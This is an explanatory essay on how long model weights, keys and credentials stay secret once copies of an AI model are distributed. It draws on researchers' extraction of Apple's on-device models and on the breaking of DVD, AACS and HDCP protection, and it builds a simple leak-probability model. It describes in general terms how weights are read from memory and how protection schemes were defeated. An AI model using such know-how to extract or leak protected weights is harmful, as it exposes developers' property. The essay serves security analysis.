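# How long model weights and embedded keys stay secret once copies are distributed

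## What secrets travel inside a copy of a model?

The developer of an AI model can keep it on a server and take requests over a network, or can put copies on hardware that other people own, such as phones, laptops, cars or a hospital's own machines. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) lists privacy and speed as advantages of these *distributed copies*, and notes that rules in healthcare and finance often limit the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers. A local model also works without a connection. But whoever owns the hardware can spend as long as they like examining what is inside it. Makers of film discs, pay-TV cards and game consoles have faced this problem for decades, and much of what we know about how long a distributed secret lasts comes from their experience.

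### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The *weights* are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, the developer's software runs examples through the network, measures the error, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats this many times. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the developer saves them to a file.

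Most of the cost of making a model goes into producing its weights. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites a reported $78 million in training costs for OpenAI's GPT-4, and an estimate of less than half a cent for producing about 750 words with a finished model. According to RAND, someone who obtains the weights needs only computing power and the architecture, the plan of the network that fixes which number multiplies what, to use the model. A developer can hardly count on keeping the architecture secret, since many employees need to know it, an engineer can leave with it memorised, and an outsider may be able to infer it from how the weights are arranged.

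A model also has smaller parts. A language model, for example, needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces and assigns each piece a number. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) searched Apple's operating systems for built-in models. They recovered the network that sorts US-English text messages on iPhones, but could not find the component that turns a message into the network's input. They had to invent a substitute, so their results for that model are only approximate. The real component must reach the phone somehow, so its absence from what they recovered probably means little more than extra work for an attacker.

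How much computing power a holder needs depends on the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes (2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 bytes); the cloud company Hyperstack measured the download at 1.56 terabytes. The code to run it is free. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement from the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, reports that one command starts K3 on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, or on at least sixteen of the B200 generation. Few people own that hardware, whereas a phone model runs on the phone it came with. But 1.56 terabytes fits on an ordinary hard disk, so the size of a large model limits who can use a leaked copy far more than who can keep one.

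Copying a file of weights reproduces every bit, so even a copy of a copy is as good as the original. The owner still has the original and may not notice that it was copied. Anyone can check that two files match by comparing their hashes, which are short numbers computed from the files' contents that in practice never come out the same for two different files. Agyemang and colleagues compared the hashes of Apple's models this way. All 22 models that they found in one of Apple's file formats in iPadOS 26.0.1 had the same hashes as their counterparts in iOS 26.0.

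### The kinds of secret

The weights are normally a *shared secret*. Every copy of a given version holds the same numbers, so opening one copy reveals the contents of all the others. (When the method of attack also works on the other copies, security engineers call it a class break.) But a company may ship different versions to different countries. Apple's message filters for India, Brazil and the United States differ in design as well as in their weights.

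After a leak, a developer can send a new model to the devices in the field, but the old file still works for whoever has it. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where people share code and models, can delete the copies they host. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a real barrier to casual users, though motivated ones can still find a copy elsewhere. A new version does make the leaked one out of date, but how soon varies widely. Some of Apple's models change only with the operating system, while others arrive as separate downloads. On an iPhone X still running iOS 16.7, Agyemang and colleagues found six message-filter files, four of which were byte-for-byte identical to files in iOS 26.1, so someone who had taken those four from the old phone would have had the current version.

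*Encryption* scrambles a file so that only someone with the right *key*, a short string of bits, can restore it. A developer can encrypt the weights before shipping them, but the device needs the unscrambled weights to run the model. It must therefore hold the key or be able to fetch it, and in an ordinary device the weights then sit unscrambled in memory while the model runs. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a paper on shielding language models in phones, cites an earlier finding that most mobile apps leave their models unprotected, and that the others encrypt the file but still allow an attacker to read the weights from memory. Downloading the model again for each use does not help much either, because someone with full control of a device can intercept the model as it loads, as *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes. Apple seems not to have encrypted its weights. Agyemang and colleagues found readable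 weights in 368 of the 1,137 model files and bundles they collected, and recognised no encryption in any of the formats Apple uses for weights. Some of the remaining files only needed a reader written for their format.

A developer can use one key for all devices or a different key for each. Separate keys add little protection if the weights are identical, because an attacker who opens one copy doesn't need the other keys. Changing the key protects only files sent out afterward. Anyone who kept an earlier file can still open it with the old key.

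The app around the model may hold *login credentials*, the passwords or tokens that identify it to the developer's servers. The developer can build the same credential into every copy, or the server can issue a different one to each user at sign-in. Credentials are the easiest secret to replace because they work only while the developer's servers accept them. Cancelling one user's credential inconveniences only that user, but cancelling a shared one cuts off every legitimate copy of the app until it updates.

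The app's code and settings also reveal internal details, which are usually the same in every copy. On the virtual iPhone that Agyemang and colleagues set up for their tests, a file beside the US message filter shows that a message counts as promotional if it scores above 0.85. All 166 bundles in one of Apple's newer formats carry internal build labels, which outsiders could use to link releases or spot unannounced models. One file includes the address of an internal storage location, but the address led nowhere when the researchers tried it. None of these details is a credential. The researchers reported the labels and the address to Apple, which answered that neither crossed a security boundary. A later release can change a label or a threshold, but people who have read the old one still know it.

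The remaining secrets are inside the weights themselves. A developer can train a model to respond in an unusual way to a *trigger phrase* that nobody else knows, or to carry a *fingerprint*, a hidden mark that identifies the model or the customer who received that copy. The behaviour is spread across the weights, so there is no separate file to find or delete, and anyone who copies the weights copies it too. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, treats such marks as a way to prove ownership after a model has been distributed. A trigger phrase is the same in every copy unless the developer makes variants, which it must do if the mark is to show which customer leaked the model. To replace a phrase, the developer has to change the weights and ship them again, and copies already distributed keep the old phrase.

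### Who holds a copy

Bengio and colleagues rank models on a seven-step scale of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, code and training data anyone can download. The scale describes what the developer permits, but where the weights are stored matters more for leaks. A person allowed to use a model only through a button in a browser may have all of its weights on their own disk.

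Anyone can hold a copy of a model with *openly published weights*. Moonshot, for example, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own servers from 23 October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot had reason to protect the weights for those twelve days. After that, guarding particular copies was pointless, as RAND remarks of published models in general. Moonshot's licence still requires companies that sell the model as a service and earn more than $20 million a year to sign an agreement with it, but this restricts use without keeping anything secret. Other parts of a model can stay private. Moonshot withheld the complete training data of the earlier Kimi K3, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

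*Consumer devices* come next. Google's Chrome browser downloads Gemini Nano, a small language model, to computers that can run it. Kerns (2026), in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants*, reports Google's confirmation that the download takes about 4 gigabytes. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* says its reporter found the file, named weights.bin, in a normally hidden folder on his own Mac. He deleted the folder, and the file was back within minutes. Alexander Hanff, the researcher in the headline, estimates that a mid-range rollout would reach 500 million devices. If that is roughly right, more machines hold Gemini Nano than hold most openly published models. Open weights still belong at the top of the list because anyone who has them can read the file or pass it on without getting around any protection.

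Some organisations will not let their data leave the building, so they have the model installed on *their own servers*. Google has sold Gemini this way since 2025, on machines in the customer's data centre. Far fewer parties hold these copies, and the developer knows each one by name and has a contract with it, so it could hope to trace a leak.

With *partner clouds*, a handful of large companies hold the copies. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, point out that OpenAI, among others, gives up physical control of the hardware that serves its models because it rents chips in other companies' data centres. It still runs its own software there, but the weights go into the chips' memory when the service starts and stay there, unencrypted, for as long as it runs.

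The last form is *API-only serving*. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of rules for how one program sends requests to another. The user sends text to the server and gets an answer back, while the weights stay on the server. Sims explains in *Google Chrome has been silently pushing a 4GB AI model* that Chrome's AI Mode, the AI feature users are most likely to notice, runs on Google's servers and does not use the 4-gigabyte file. This form overlaps with partner clouds, since a service that looks like a plain API to its users may run on rented machines. In either case, users don't receive a copy of the weights, though some of the developer's staff can still access one.

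### Four dates

"How long did it stay secret?" has several answers, depending on which events one measures between. *Shipping* is the day the first copy leaves the developer's control. *First extraction* is the day someone gets the secret out of a copy. There may follow a period of *private circulation*, in which the secret passes among a few people who have reasons to keep it to themselves. The *public leak* comes when anyone who looks can obtain it. The order is fixed:

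shipping ≤ first extraction ≤ private circulation ≤ public leak

Any two of these can fall on the same day, and the later ones may never come.

Apple released iOS 26.0 in September 2025, and Agyemang and colleagues were running tests on models from it by 1 August 2026. First extraction therefore took eleven months at most. It may have taken only a day, since nobody knows whether someone else extracted the weights earlier. The researchers published their analysis but not the weights, so their work was an extraction and not a public leak. The distinction is small here because anyone can download Apple's system images, and the tool that opens them is also public. A leak date is most informative when it marks the posting of a copy that others can use without repeating the extraction.

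Histories of leaks mostly record only the shipping date and the date of the public leak, and the latter is often just the date of the first news story. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, of a leading model leaking irreversibly, citing an article of 8 March 2023 about Meta's LLaMA and another of 31 January 2024 about a model from the French company Mistral. The first extraction usually has a known date only if a researcher published it or a hobbyist boasted about it, and private circulation almost never has one. The recorded interval is therefore an upper limit on how long the secret was kept from the most capable person trying to get it, and the true time could be much shorter.

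Secrets that someone extracted but never published are missing from the record. Bengio and colleagues write that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights. This does not contradict RAND, because Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers before it leaked, and passing on a copy is different from breaking in to take one. But the lack of a documented theft is weak evidence that none had occurred, because an intelligence service or competitor with a stolen model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

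## Why can one broken copy expose all the others?

Most people who own a phone with a model inside will never try to get the weights out. That protects the developer only if the few who succeed can't pass them on to everyone else. In 2002 four Microsoft engineers (Biddle, England and colleagues) gave the best-known argument that they can. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* concluded that copy protection probably could not keep songs, films and programs from circulating free of charge. Independent security experts had agreed on this for some years, as the technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2002) pointed out. The paper drew attention partly because Microsoft had until then favoured copy protection.

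### The darknet argument

The argument rests on three assumptions:

1. If an object is widely distributed, some of its users will have it in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy an object if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users to each other.

An "object" here is anything that fits in a file. Biddle and colleagues used *darknet* for whatever network grows up under these conditions, including friends who swap disks by hand. (The word has since come to mean hidden websites.)

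Removing the protection from one copy takes skill, but anyone can copy the unprotected file that results. Someone may also get hold of a copy before the publisher adds any protection. Each person who receives the unprotected file can then supply it to others. Von Lohmann (2004) writes in *Measuring the Digital Millennium Copyright Act against the Darknet* that all it takes is "one leak". He was answering lobbyists and lawmakers in the United States who accepted that experts would beat any protection but hoped that it would act as a speed bump for everyone else. It doesn't slow ordinary users down, because the file they download is already unprotected.

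How fast the file spreads depends on the darknet. Biddle and colleagues list what a darknet needs: a way to put objects in, a network to carry them, devices to play them on, a means of search, and storage. Lawyers had most success against search. Napster, the service that made file sharing popular, left the files on its users' machines but kept a central index, and it lost users once courts made it police what the index offered. Biddle and colleagues reason that even sophisticated protection would be useless if files reached everyone interested at once, while even a weak system would work well if people swapped files only within isolated circles, since somebody in each circle would have to break it. Real networks fall in between, but they had no measurements of where.

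Model files are easy to download over today's connections. In 2002 most people still connected through 56-kilobit modems, which would have taken more than six days to download a file the size of Gemini Nano, the 4-gigabyte model in Chrome. A 100-megabit line can download Gemini Nano in about five minutes and Kimi K3, which is 1.56 terabytes, in about a day and a half.

Biddle and colleagues limit their claim to mass-market goods, which reach thousands or millions of practically anonymous users. They exclude military, industrial and personal secrets, which few people normally hold. Their argument covers the Gemini Nano file, but it doesn't show that weights will leak from a developer's own servers or from a handful of cloud companies. A model installed in a customer's data centre falls between these cases. Biddle and colleagues considered companies less of a threat than consumers, because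 most companies try to obey the law and police their own networks. Demand also matters. Von Lohmann gives the example of one person's medical records, which few strangers would want.

The first assumption generalises from experience, and in 2002 there was little experience to draw on. According to Biddle and colleagues, existing systems typically gave protection for "months to years", but most protected material that few people wanted or that was also on sale unprotected. The DVD system did protect something valuable, and it was broken soon after home computers and internet connections could handle video. In 2008 EFF, the digital-rights group where von Lohmann had worked on his paper, wrote that events were still proving the assumptions true. EFF campaigns against copy protection, so it is not neutral, but its evidence of customers copying protected goods matches the argument's prediction.

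### When the method spreads too

An attacker who breaks one copy may learn how to break others. Biddle and colleagues call a system weak against "break once, break everywhere" if a break on one device also works on all others of its class, and strong if the knowledge gained from one device doesn't help with the next. Their example of a weak system was DVD copy protection, because people shared a working program for removing it and even printed the code on T-shirts.

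In *Class Breaks*, Schneier (2016) compares two kinds of door lock to show what makes a class break different. Someone who picks a mechanical lock must start again at the next door, even if its lock has the same design. With hotels' electronic locks, an attacker may find a flaw that lets them make a card for every door. They can also put the attack into software and give it to people with no skill.

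This kind of strength gives weights only limited protection, because they are normally the same on every phone. It does help protect whatever differs between copies, such as a login credential issued to one user. It also helps protect the next model. After a class break, an attacker can open the new release with the old tool until the developer repairs the flaw. A strong system forces the attacker to repeat the work, but only on one device.

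The damage also depends on how many people share each secret. Biddle and colleagues observe that a pay-TV company's exposure to piracy grows in proportion to the number of customers who share a key. Pay-TV companies limit the damage by changing the key every few seconds. A key that arrives late is useless unless the viewer recorded the scrambled signal, whereas old model weights still work.

Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2003), in *Self-Protecting Digital Content*, agreed that most commercial systems "fail catastrophically" after one compromise, but blamed the systems' design. Credit cards then relied on easily forged magnetic stripes, yet card networks held fraud below 0.1% by detecting it and responding. Kocher and colleagues proposed doing the same for films by putting fresh protection code on each new disc. Their firm sold such technology, but they conceded that no player or disc could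 stop people sharing files already online. The comparison with cards also doesn't carry over to models, because a developer can't cancel a copied file the way a bank cancels a stolen card number.

### A simple model

Suppose that *N* people hold a secret, and that each leaks it at the same rate *r*, whatever the others do. The chance that one of them has kept it until time *t* is exp(−*rt*), where exp is the exponential function. The secret survives only if everyone keeps it, so we multiply the *N* chances together and get exp(−*Nrt*). The chance of at least one leak is what remains:

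P(leak by time *t*) = 1 − exp(−*Nrt*)

The average wait for the first leak is 1/(*Nr*).

If the leak rate is 1% a year per holder, a single holder would keep the secret for a century on average. With 20 holders, the chance of a leak within a year is about 18%, and the average wait is five years. With 1,000 equally reliable holders, the chance is about 57% within one month, and the average wait is about five weeks. Since *N* and *r* appear only as a product, going from 1,000 holders to 20 reduces the risk as much as making every holder fifty times more reliable. A developer may well find it easier to cut the number of holders.

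The formula assumes that holders can leak the secret from the first day. A phone's owner usually can't, because somebody must first work out how to extract it. If that takes a fixed time *d*, the chance of a leak is zero until then and 1 − exp(−*Nr*(*t* − *d*)) afterwards, and the average wait becomes *d* + 1/(*Nr*). If the first break takes six months and *r* is 1% a year, the leak comes after about seven months on average with 1,000 holders, and after six months and an hour with a million. For a product with that many owners, the secret lasts little longer than it takes to break the protection, and further sales make almost no difference. An employee who can already read the unencrypted weights faces no such delay, so in that case the average wait depends only on the number of employees with access and their reliability.

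### Where the model goes wrong

*N* should count the people who are both able and willing to try extracting the model, because the formula can fail badly if *N* is simply the number of copies. One researcher estimated that Chrome's model, Gemini Nano, might reach 500 million devices. If *N* were 500 million, then at 1% a year and with no delay, the average wait for a leak would be six seconds. But hardly any of these owners could extract a protected model, and fewer would bother. Nobody knows the right fraction, but if it is one owner in ten million, *N* is 50 and the average wait is two years. If it is one in 100,000, *N* is 5,000 and the wait is about a week.

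Sometimes the number of devices is irrelevant. Agyemang and colleagues took their Apple models from system images that anyone can download, so they could have done the same if Apple had sold only one iPhone. One determined person with one copy may have a leak rate of several times a year, far above the rate the formula assumes for an average owner. The rate also depends on demand, because more people will put time into extracting a model that can write software than one that sorts text messages.

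If holders differ but still act independently, the formula still works with *Nr* replaced by the sum of their individual rates. A thousand people at 1% a year add up to ten leaks a year. The total is the same for 999 people who would never leak and one who would leak after about five weeks on average. The average rate across all holders can therefore be quite misleading when one of them is careless.

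Films provide some evidence of how unequal holders are. Byers, Cranor and colleagues, in *Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in the Movie Production and Distribution Process*, searched file-sharing networks for 312 popular films and found 285 copies, covering 183 of them. Industry insiders appeared to have leaked 77% of the copies. Judging by a site that indexed the networks, only 5% of the films already out on DVD had first appeared online after their DVD release. Insiders usually leaked first, even though there are far fewer of them than DVD buyers. They had the films earlier, and by the time a buyer could leak one it was often already online, so the figures don't show that buyers were more honest. A developer's staff likewise have the weights before the first phone carrying them ships.

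The most doubtful assumption is that holders leak independently. Schneier compares ordinary break-ins to burglaries and house fires, which strike different homes at different times, and class breaks to floods, which reach the whole neighbourhood or nobody. Suppose there is one chance in ten that 1,000 devices share a flaw. If they do, each holder leaks at a rate of 10% a year, and if they don't, none can leak. The average rate is still 1% a year. But the chance of at least one leak by the end of the first month is about 10%, and hardly rises after that, compared with 57% in the first month for independent holders. Shared protection can therefore make an early leak less likely, but it exposes every device if the flaw exists.

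In practice the chance would probably keep rising because, as Schneier adds, attackers, unlike floods, study the defences they face. They look for flaws and can build on each other's partial results. New tools may also make old protection easier to break. Swire (2015), in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, argues that government secrets that would once have lasted 25 or 50 years now come out sooner, largely because of changes in information technology. A constant *r* is therefore at best a rough approximation over a few years.

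### Can anyone measure the leak rate?

The 1% in these examples is made up. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate real rates to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would have been exposed long ago. He used three secrets that insiders had exposed: PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. For each, he counted the people who might have known and the years until exposure. He assumed the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by that time, and solved for the rate per person.

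| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year | Average wait with 1,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00041% | 244 years |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00042% | 238 years |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% | 4 years |
| Example used above | – | – | 1% | 5 weeks |

The numbers of people, years and leak rates for the three secrets come from Grimes, and the average waits are calculated as 1/(*Nr*). His highest rate is about 60 times his lowest, and the rate in the 1% example is about 40 times his highest. Grimes calculated that even at the lowest rate, at most 1,257 people could share a secret for ten years with less than a 5% risk of exposure. He suspects that conspiracies last more because they have few members than because those members are unusually discreet.

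Grimes's formula resembles the one above but gives very different answers for large groups. He first works out the chance that at least one of *N* people leaks within a year, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is each person's yearly chance of leaking, and then uses it as if it were the expected number of leaks per year. A chance can't exceed 1, so under his formula the average wait can't fall below a year, however many people know. For 1,000 holders with a yearly chance of 1% each, it gives about an 8% chance of a leak in the first month, where the simple model gives 57%. The answer also depends on the unit of time. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), Grimes reused his lowest rate but counted in weeks, and found that a secret shared by the 2.1 million employees of ten telecoms companies would reach even odds of exposure in five weeks. With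 years as the unit, the same formula gives about 36 weeks.

Critics found a separate error within days of the first paper. In some of Grimes's graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out fell as the conspirators died, which is impossible. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader's comment on the journal's website, traced this to a formula that holds only when the number of conspirators stays constant. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced it with one that adds up the leak rate over the whole period. The yearly ceiling and his results for groups of constant size did not change.

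The estimates have worse problems. For PRISM, Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the true number may have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, the leak rate would be a hundred times higher. Grimes chose the larger number deliberately, so that no one could say his rate was too high. But Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, describes an error in the other direction. All three secrets came out, and secrets that never did can't be counted, so the sample is biased towards secrets that leak. We don't know which error is larger. Hagen also finds the cases too different to share a rate, and notes that the Tuskegee researchers had been publishing their work in medical journals all along. The handling editor of Grimes's paper replied to similar complaints that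 three estimates were better than none. That is fair, but the estimates differ by a factor of 60, which is too much for predicting when a particular secret will leak.

A better estimate of this kind also wouldn't carry over directly to weights. Grimes left out exposure by outsiders, who are the main worry when a model runs on strangers' phones. His insiders also had to convince people. Hagen recalls that Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and that little came of it. Edward Snowden, who exposed PRISM in 2013, had documents to prove his account. Someone who leaks a model doesn't have to persuade anybody, because people who download the file can check it by running it.

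## How long did the secret keys of DVD, Blu-ray and HDMI last?

The dates for film protection are firmer than those for Grimes's conspiracies, because anyone can test a published key and the posts announcing the keys are dated. Three systems put secrets into millions of devices: CSS for DVD (1996), HDCP for the cables between players and screens (2000), and AACS for HD DVD and Blu-ray, the rival high-definition discs of 2006. CSS's secrets lasted about three years. AACS was far better designed, yet hobbyists were collecting its keys after eight months. HDCP's central secret stayed unpublished for more than ten years, although within two years researchers had explained how to compute it.

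### DVD: about three years

Hollywood refused to release its best films on DVD without copy protection, so engineers added the Content Scramble System (CSS) in a rush, according to Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* (2020). In CSS, a title key encrypts the film, a disc key encrypts the title key, and the disc carries 409 copies of the disc key, each encrypted with a different player key. A player uses its own key to decrypt the disc key, then decrypts the title key and the film. All players of one model had the same keys, according to *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005), a report by the consultancy Independent Security Evaluators. If a player key leaked, studios could leave the copy of the disc key encrypted with it off future discs.

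DVD's keys were only 40 bits long, because US rules restricted the export of stronger encryption. That allows about 1.1 trillion keys, and a fast home computer of 1999 could try them all within a day. Mistakes in the design made the keys much easier still to find. Anderson puts their effective length at 16 bits, or 65,536 possibilities, and writes that the weakness was already known when DVD went on sale.

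The break came through a DVD player program for PCs made by a company called Xing. Makers of such programs had to disguise their code so that nobody could easily read the keys, but Xing left its keys largely exposed. On 22 September 1999 a contact told Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, that a programmer known as "the nomad" had found the decryption code. Johansen added a simple interface and released the result, DeCSS, on 6 October. Anderson credits Johansen with the reverse engineering, but the Norwegian appeals court that acquitted him in 2003 attributed it to the nomad. Another group had released a program that copied some discs a few weeks before DeCSS, so the first extraction was earlier still, though nobody knows by how much. Some of the demand came from users of Linux, a free operating system, who could not otherwise watch the discs they had bought because they had no licensed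 player.

The source code of DeCSS leaked before the end of October. In November Frank Stevenson, who had studied it, published a method that recovered a disc key in under 18 seconds on a home computer. His attacks on the weak cipher also made it possible to work out all the other player keys, so leaving one key off new discs no longer protected them. Even before his attacks, CSS was only as secret as the least careful manufacturer's software, because every player key opened every disc.

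Industry lawyers obtained injunctions against people who put DeCSS online. Many saw this as censorship, and the code spread to foreign websites, songs and a haiku. Anderson concludes that the injunctions only made it spread more widely. But the format survived the leak, and by 2008 Disney was making most of its money from DVDs.

### Cancelling one key among millions

CSS could cancel a key only for a whole model of player. To shut out a single device, a system needs different keys in each device and an efficient way to reach every device except the one whose keys leaked. Anderson describes how Eurocrypt, a pay-TV system, did this for the smartcards in its subscribers' set-top boxes.

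Take eight cards, numbered 1 to 8. The operator arranges them in a tree: four pairs, two groups of four, and one group of all eight. Each pair and each group of four has a key, and the group of all eight has the master key, which gives access to the programmes. A card stores its own key and the keys of every group it belongs to. Now suppose that pirates copy card 3. They have its own key, the keys of pair 3–4 and group 1–4, and the master key. The operator replaces the three shared keys by broadcasting five messages:

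1. a new key for pair 3–4, encrypted with card 4's own key
2. a new key for group 1–4, encrypted with the key of pair 1–2
3. the same group key, encrypted with the new key of pair 3–4
4. a new master key, encrypted with the new key of group 1–4
5. the same master key, encrypted with the key of group 5–8

Seven cards can now work out the new master key. Card 3 and its copies receive all five messages but hold none of the keys that open them.

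Doubling the number of cards adds one level to the tree and two messages to the broadcast. Ten million cards need 24 levels and 2 × 24 − 1 = 47 messages, in line with Anderson's figure of fewer than fifty. Pay-TV systems could typically send about ten messages a second, so the whole change takes about five seconds. Sending each card its own message would take more than eleven days. The operator still has to find out which card leaked, and pirates can combine keys from several cards in one forgery.

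Disc players are harder to update than set-top boxes because many are never online. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*, by Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, presents a revocation method for devices that cannot collect updates. Lotspiech explains elsewhere that such a player must rely on its original keys and whatever the current disc contains. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) uses a version of this method.

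It also arranges the players in a tree, but the keys in the players never change. There is a key for every group made up of all the players on one branch except those on a smaller branch within it. To shut out player 3 of eight, the studio encrypts the disc with the key for "everyone except 3", which the other seven players can compute. To shut out players 3 and 6, it uses two keys, one for "1 to 4 except 3" and one for "5 to 8 except 6". A disc never needs more than about two entries for each player shut out, however many players there are.

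Storing the keys of all the sets a player belongs to would take a lot of memory, so the player stores a few hundred *device keys* and computes the others, called *processing keys*, when it needs them. The arithmetic appears in a reader's comment under *AACS* (2007) on Freedom to Tinker, a blog hosted by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). The tree has room for about two billion players, divided into 512 branches of 22 levels each. A player needs one device key for the smallest branch it sits on, two for the next and so on up to 22, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + 22 = 253.

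### AACS: new keys, new breaks

The first AACS discs went on sale on 18 April 2006. On 26 December a user called muslix64 on Doom9, a forum about disc copying, posted a program for copying HD DVDs and reported finding title keys in a computer's memory while a software player was running. As with CSS, a title key decrypts one film. By January websites claimed to have the title keys of about fifty HD DVDs, a third of those sold on Amazon, according to Princeton CITP's *AACS*. WinDVD, a popular player program, left the keys in memory after it finished playing a disc.

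On 11 February 2007 another Doom9 member, Arnezami, published a processing key that opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market. AACS had given players different device keys to prevent this kind of damage. But Princeton CITP observed that all the discs so far listed the same 512 processing keys. Each player could compute exactly one of them, so any of the 512 was enough to open every disc. If the studios had put different lists on different discs, Arnezami would have had to extract and publish many keys, and each would have given a further clue to the player they came from. The single key narrowed the search only to 0.2% of all possible players. A reader objected that reusing the list was sound practice because AACS had a separate mechanism for tracing leaks, but no disc seen up to then used that mechanism.

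Schneier on Security's *More AACS Cracking* (2007) remarked that both disc formats had been built to recover from breaks, so the real test was how well they would protect future films. The AACS licensing authority could have cancelled the leaked keys at once, but the affected programs would then have stopped playing new discs for honest customers, so it waited until the software makers had issued free updates. New keys alone would not have been enough, because attackers could have found them by repeating their earlier steps. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) explains that the makers also had to restructure their software, which took months. The article predicted that attackers would extract the new keys within about three weeks.

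The first discs that refused the old keys went on sale on 22 May 2007. Five days earlier SlySoft, an Antiguan company that sold copying software, had released an update that could copy them. It had apparently taken a key from a different player and kept it in reserve until the authority cancelled the others, according to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007). On 23 May an anonymous reader posted the new processing key in a comment on Freedom to Tinker. The authority kept issuing new versions of the key list, with these results where both dates are known:

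| Version | First discs on sale | First known break | Time it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 11 February 2007 | 299 days |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | broken 5 days before sale |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | less than a day |
| 9 | about 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | about 6½ months |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | about 6 months |

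(The date for version 1 is when the processing key came out. Title keys came out earlier.) The intervals in the last two rows may be longer only because they were measured differently. They end with hobbyists' posts on Doom9, whereas the short intervals seem to end with updates to SlySoft's program, which could copy discs without its makers publishing a key. SlySoft may well have broken the later versions before the hobbyists did.

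Under its licence, the authority also had to give manufacturers 90 days' notice before cancelling their keys. Even without that requirement, pressing and shipping new discs would have taken several weeks. An attacker who has extracted keys from several players can therefore release them one at a time and gain months with each.

Cancelling a key protects only future discs. Each disc carries its own list of accepted keys, so a disc pressed in 2006 still accepts a key that the authority cancelled in 2007. This gave attackers leverage over the authority. Suppose an attacker keeps some device keys private and publishes only the title keys of some films. If the authority cancels the device keys, the attacker has no more reason to hide them and can publish them, which opens every older disc. Freedom to Tinker argued that the authority would sometimes do better to leave a broken key alone, and that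 clever attackers would publish title keys just slowly enough that cancelling the device keys was never worthwhile.

The authority could still identify hidden keys if the attacker offered decryption to the public through a website. It could submit a fake disc header that only half of all players could open, see whether the site succeeded, and repeat the test on the half that remained. In the simplest case, about 31 tests would identify one player among two billion. An attacker could avoid these tests by giving access only to friends.

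Independent Security Evaluators had warned in a 2005 report, before any AACS disc was on sale, that cancelling individual players would fail after a class break, since the attacker could extract keys from another player of the same model. The authority would have to cancel the whole model, including the players of honest owners. The report favoured adding the disc-based code from Kocher's firm as a second layer of protection on top of AACS. It also argued that even weak protection is worth something if it delays piracy briefly, because piracy does most of its financial damage in the first few weeks after a film's release. A delay of a few weeks would be worth less to the developer of an AI model that stays competitive for a year.

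### The letters about "09 F9"

Arnezami's processing key was 16 bytes long, and people referred to it by its first two, 09 F9. In April 2007, after the key had been on a few websites for about two months, the AACS authority began sending letters demanding its removal. The letters relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that bans tools for getting around copy protection. Thousands of people responded by posting the key themselves.

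Digg, a site where users voted for links, complied with its takedown letter on 1 May and began deleting posts. Users added new ones faster than the staff could remove them, and for a while the whole front page consisted of links to the key. Digg stopped deleting posts that night, and its founder posted the key himself. A Google search the next morning found nearly 300,000 pages with the key, and by Friday there were almost 700,000. The Linux source code contained a copy until 2024.

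Freedom to Tinker's *Why the 09ers Are So Upset* attributes the revolt to anger at censorship and at the idea that a company could own a number. It also argues that the letters made little sense, because the authority's real aim was to stop people from sharing films, and if it couldn't stop them from sharing gigabytes, it had no hope of stopping them from sharing 16 bytes. The authority maintained that the published key was no real threat to AACS. AI developers may likewise find the key to an encrypted model much harder to recall than the model itself, since a key fits in a comment or a photograph of a T-shirt.

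### HDCP: forty devices reveal the master secret

HDCP, or High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection, encrypts the picture on its way from a player to a screen over HDMI and other cables. Intel developed it, and the first specification dates from February 2000. A player and a television connected for the first time must agree on a secret key without contacting a server, so a licensing authority gives each device a public vector and a private vector in advance. The public vector is a list of twenty 0s and twenty 1s in some order, and the private vector is a list of forty large numbers. The devices exchange public vectors, and each adds up its own private numbers at the positions where the other's public vector has a 1. Both get the same sum, which an eavesdropper cannot calculate from the public vectors alone.

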